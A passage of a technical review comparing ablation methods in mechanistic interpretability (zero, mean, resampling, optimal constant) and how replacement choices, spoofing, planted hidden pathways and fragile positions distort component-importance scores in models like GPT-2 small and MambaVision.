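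Conclusions that compare one ablation with another may depend less on the choice of replacement than individual scores do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero ablation to test circuits for six tasks in five models. It found that, for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit damages the task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. With one of the two methods for finding circuits, the damage differed by only 0.7 points. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Any general damage from the replacement affects both sides of the comparison, so some of it cancels out.

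### Replacing almost everything

The effect of the replacement seems to grow as researchers replace more of the model. In the grammar study, zeroing 0.5% of units lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for chosen units and 1.0 for random ones. With 5% of units, the drops were 15.2 and 12.7 points, so most of the damage no longer depended on the choice of units. Some of the extra damage must come from losing more information, but zeroing more units also leaves more room for damage caused by the replacement values.

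The largest difference comes from the keep-only test in *Through the Looking Glass*, where 33% of predictions survived under zeros but only 3% under resampling. The higher rate under zeros is partly an artefact of how components' contributions cancel. In this model, built on the GPT-2 small design, the negative contributions to the predicted token's logit add up to about twenty times the net contribution, which is positive. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these negative contributions, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

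A related experiment in the same paper zeroed every component at the position of the prediction. The model still produced the same token in 12% of cases, using only the starting vector. A circuit can therefore appear to pass a keep-only test without contributing anything, unless the researcher excludes such cases. This study excluded them when it searched for the smallest sufficient sets.

The size of those sets depended much less on the replacement. In two searches for a small set of components that could reproduce a prediction, the median size was 16 when zeros replaced the other components, and 18 when they were replaced with a linear estimate of what each layer would normally add. So a fixed circuit may reproduce a prediction under one replacement but not another, even though a small circuit exists for each. Neither search used means or resampling.

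Benchmarks can avoid some of this confusion by fixing the replacement in advance. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks methods for finding circuits, replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from a paired prompt. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) scored 5.6 on it, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method repeatedly picks a circuit size at random, blends paired-prompt activations into the components outside the circuit, and adjusts its ranking of components to preserve the original answer. Using the same source of replacements for the search and the test avoids the mismatch that affected X-Proportion. But a high score does not show that the circuit would still work with zeros, means or independently drawn activations as replacements.

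The choice of replacement therefore seems to matter more under two conditions, though the evidence for each is thin. When a component's mean activation is far from zero, zero and mean ablation give different results, almost by definition, but this does not predict how either compares with resampling. All three methods can give different results when most of the model is replaced, and the clearest evidence for that comes from one small model.

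Mean and resampling ablation can also give different results because a resampled activation carries information about the answer to another prompt. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's activations with means, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used activations from another prompt, accuracy was 0%, because they always paired the athlete with one from a different sport. If they had drawn the other athlete independently and the three sports were equally common, a third of the draws would have matched the sport, and accuracy would again have been about 33%. The other two thirds would still have given the model a clear signal for the wrong sport, which is worse than no signal.

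## Does resampling measure importance any better?

Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of the original information and "spoofing" for the extra damage caused by what the replacement adds. When an activation from another athlete leads the model to name the wrong sport, the extra damage would be spoofing, because the model treats the input as a different input. Spoofing can also happen when the replacement contradicts what other components have computed, which puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

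Redwood chose resampling to keep activations realistic. But a realistic activation from another input also gives the rest of the model convincing false information, so the score may reflect the effect of that false information as much as the loss of the information the component normally provides.

### False information can dominate the score

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and uses one component to tell them apart. Without this information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the model instead receives the component's activation on the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

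Real models are rarely completely certain, but the problem remains. Suppose the two inputs are equally common and the model normally gives the right label a probability of 99%. If we measure loss against the model's normal output, guessing 50/50 gives a loss of about 0.64. Resampling gives an average loss of about 2.25, because half of the draws come from the wrong input. If the model is 99.9% sure, the losses are 0.69 for guessing and 3.4 for resampling. The component distinguishes the same two inputs in both cases, but its measured importance under resampling rises by about half because the model is more confident.

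### The lowest loss without the information

Li and Janson propose to measure importance as the smallest loss the model could have without the component's information about the input. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant a* that minimises the average loss:

g(a) = E[L(X, a)]

a* = the value of a that makes g(a) smallest

No other replacement that is independent of the input can do better, and the proof is short. Let R be any such replacement, whether it is zero, the mean or a random draw. Because R is independent of X, the average loss when R happens to equal a is just g(a). So

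E[L(X, R)] = E[g(R)] ≥ g(a*)

Resampling uses one constant per draw and averages the resulting losses, which are values of g. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so at least one of those constants must give a loss no higher than the average.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above the optimum comes entirely from spoofing, since the best constant, a*, contains no information about the input either. They accept that even a* may cause a little spoofing. In practice they search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean, which finds a good constant but doesn't prove that it is the best.

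### Why resampling costs twice the variance

A simple case shows how the methods are related. Suppose the component outputs a single number with mean μ and variance Var(A), the later layers multiply it by w, and the loss is the squared change in the model's output. For a constant replacement a,

loss = w² × E[(a − A(X))²] = w² × [Var(A) + (a − μ)²]

The mean is therefore the optimal constant, and mean ablation costs w² × Var(A). Zero ablation costs w² × [Var(A) + μ²]. For resampling, X and X′ are independent, so the variances of the two activations add:

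loss = w² × E[(A(X′) − A(X))²] = w² × 2 Var(A)

This is the factor of two from the earlier +1/−1 example, and half of the resampling score comes from spoofing. Resampling gives a higher score than zero ablation if the variance is greater than μ². But doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of components, so mean ablation and resampling give the same answer about which components matter most. Zero ablation can change the ranking, because μ² differs from component to component.

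### Testing the replacements on the IOI task

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task, for all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. They measured loss as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full and ablated models, which is zero when the two agree. They judged each method against paired-prompt patching, with random, distinct names in the second prompt. They consider this the best earlier measure of deletion because the two prompts share most of their words, so the replacement activation is less likely to conflict with activations elsewhere in the model.

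| Replacement | Rank correlation with paired-prompt patching | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Paired prompt | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

Resampling agrees with the yardstick's ranking of components much better than zero ablation does, but no better than mean ablation does, since the difference between 0.828 and 0.825 is negligible. Resampling also gives a higher loss than mean ablation, so it contains more spoofing by Li and Janson's standard. These results roughly match the simple case, where the two methods differ in scale but not in ranking. But the mean is the optimal constant in the simple case, whereas in GPT-2 small the optimal constant gives only a third of the mean's loss for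 the median component. The later layers must therefore respond to many of these activations in a strongly nonlinear way.

The gap is wider in keep-only tests. Li and Janson searched for circuits separately under each method, so each circuit was tested with the replacement it was chosen for. When they kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the loss with optimal constants was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. Resampling therefore gave about three times the loss of mean ablation.

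Li and Janson also tested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the hand-made one. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made a good circuit look bad. This is suggestive, but nobody knows whether the hand-made circuit is correct.

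### Could the model manage without it, or does it use it?

Optimal ablation is designed to minimize loss, so a lower loss doesn't by itself show that it is more accurate. The rank correlation is better evidence, but paired-prompt patching also reflects a choice of what to measure, since it leaves out whatever the two prompts share.

In Redwood's three-module example, optimal ablation gives M2 an importance of 0, as zero ablation did, because the optimal constant for M2 is zero, which activates the backup. Optimal ablation must also miss any other component that zero ablation misses because of a backup, since the optimal loss can't be higher than the zero-ablation loss.

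Li and Janson ask how well the model could do without the component's information, so this is not really an error in the method. Redwood asked a different question, whether the model normally uses that information, and here only resampling answers it correctly.

According to Li and Janson, later layers in a model trained with dropout learn to treat a zero as "no information", so zero ablation accurately measures the effect of deleting a component. But dropout also encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each one look less important and the whole model harder to interpret.

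### Real activations in unreal combinations

A resampled activation can be inconsistent with the network's other activations. Li and Janson think almost any replacement will be, because the other neurons in a layer usually come close to determining any one neuron's value.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a circle to prove that combining parts of two possible activations can produce an impossible one. Suppose a network's activations are pairs of numbers that always lie within a distance r of some centre. Measured from that centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both possible. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They extend the proof to every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes, where each number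 can vary independently of the others.

Moving an activation outside its normal range is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. Similarly, if a later layer uses only the sign of a number, changing the number's size makes no difference.

Grant and colleagues call the change pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. They build a small network with two classes, A and B, and add the average difference between the classes to each of the two B activations. The network then answers A, as intended, but for one of the activations the answer comes entirely from a hidden unit that outputs zero on every normal input. A researcher could mistake this route for the way the network normally recognises A. A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect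 on the inputs a researcher tests but change the answer on others.

### Pathways planted in language models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit switches on only when its input exceeds the highest value found on any test prompt, so the models' normal answers stay the same. Liu and Chen then changed activations to turn one answer into another, such as "he" into "she". If the new answer disappeared when they switched the planted pathways off, they knew the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

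On the pronoun task, altered activations that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were, so a large distance from normal was not a good warning sign. Liu and Chen scored two standard distance measures by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the scores fell between 0.21 and 0.46. They suggest that a small alteration can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

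Their alternative forces neurons later in the network back into the range they have on normal inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions as suspect.

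That figure is only partly reassuring, because the same check can miss wrong-mechanism successes. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual, the check caught at most 2.6% of these successes. They also trained an intervention to change the answer while barring it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The results were less reassuring in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the intervention's successes on subject–verb agreement were suspect when they barred only a few directions.

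Much of this evidence comes from changing selected directions within an activation, often directions that an optimiser chose because they produce the desired answer. Resampling a whole head involves no such search, so it has less chance of activating a hidden pathway. The closest intervention in Liu and Chen's study replaced the entire residual stream at one position with its value from another prompt, and none of its successes were suspect in any unmodified model. But replacing the entire stream keeps all the numbers at that position consistent with each other, whereas resampling one head mixes its output with the rest of the original stream. It is still unknown how often plain resampling activates hidden pathways.

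### Fragile positions

A component can also look important because it sits at a point where the network is sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, another way of moving information between parts of an image. Mean ablation adds a certain change to the residual stream:

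Δ = mean activation − current activation

For comparison, they added the same numbers at the same place but in a shuffled order. The shuffled change has the same size, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

On 50,000 images, mean-ablating one block of MambaVision-T, the smallest model, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount (the 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points). For the block that seemed most important, accuracy fell by 1.13 points under mean ablation and 1.29 under shuffling, so its high rank is weak evidence about what it computes.

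Mean ablation and shuffling matched less closely in DeiT-Small, an image classifier built only from attention and MLP layers, than in MambaVision. They differed significantly in seven of DeiT-Small's twelve layers, and mean ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage. The match in MambaVision was close partly because ablating a single block does little damage there. The share of that damage that depended on the block's content was about the same as in Swin-T, an attention-based classifier like DeiT-Small.

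Kousar and Zia also tested resampling on MambaVision-T, replacing each block's activations with its activations on other images. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from mean ablation, and the same block ranked first. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven of the twelve blocks and less for none. The average damage was 0.18 points higher, an increase of about half.

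The variance calculation explains why. The average squared size of the change is twice as large under resampling, so the change itself is about √2, or 1.4, times as large. If damage grows roughly in proportion to size, we would expect an increase close to the observed one of about half. Using real activations mostly disturbed the same fragile positions more strongly, so it did not remove their effect here. Because the changes differ in size, this comparison tests the ranking of the blocks but cannot show how much of the damage under resampling depends on their content.

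Testing blocks one at a time missed most of their combined effect. Mean-ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled changes to the same blocks reduced it by at most 7.8 points, so most of the damage depended on content. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-component scores can mislead in this way because the effect of patching one component includes interactions with the current states of the others. In the IOI circuit, these interactions hide some components and inflate the importance of others. According to the paper, changing the estimator or grouping components differently creates other predictable problems.

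### Gains and losses that cancel

Resampling can even give no importance to a component that the model uses on every input. Suppose a model should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2 by mistake, so its absolute error is always 2. Under the causal scrubbing hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, the researcher can resample it.

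| Original last number | Resampled last number | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 | 16 |
| Average | | 2 | 6 |

The average absolute error is still 2, because the wrong number cancels the model's error on a quarter of the draws and doubles it on another quarter. The false hypothesis therefore passes with 100% of the loss recovered. Squared error would reveal the problem, since its average rises from 4 to 6, an increase that is again twice the variance of the resampled number.

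Resampling can fail to show that a model depends on an input, even when the loss is squared error. Suppose the correct answer is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they match, but the model outputs the first bit. It is right half the time, whether or not that bit is resampled. Neither its accuracy nor its average squared error changes, even though the model uses only the first bit.

This kind of cancellation can only happen in a model that makes mistakes, because a wrong activation can't improve the output of a model that makes none. In both examples, it would show up if we looked at the loss on each input separately, or if we compared the ablated model's output with its normal output instead of the correct answer, as Li and Janson do. Redwood preferred to compare average losses because a hypothesis that had to match the model's full behaviour would also have to explain the model's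 random noise.
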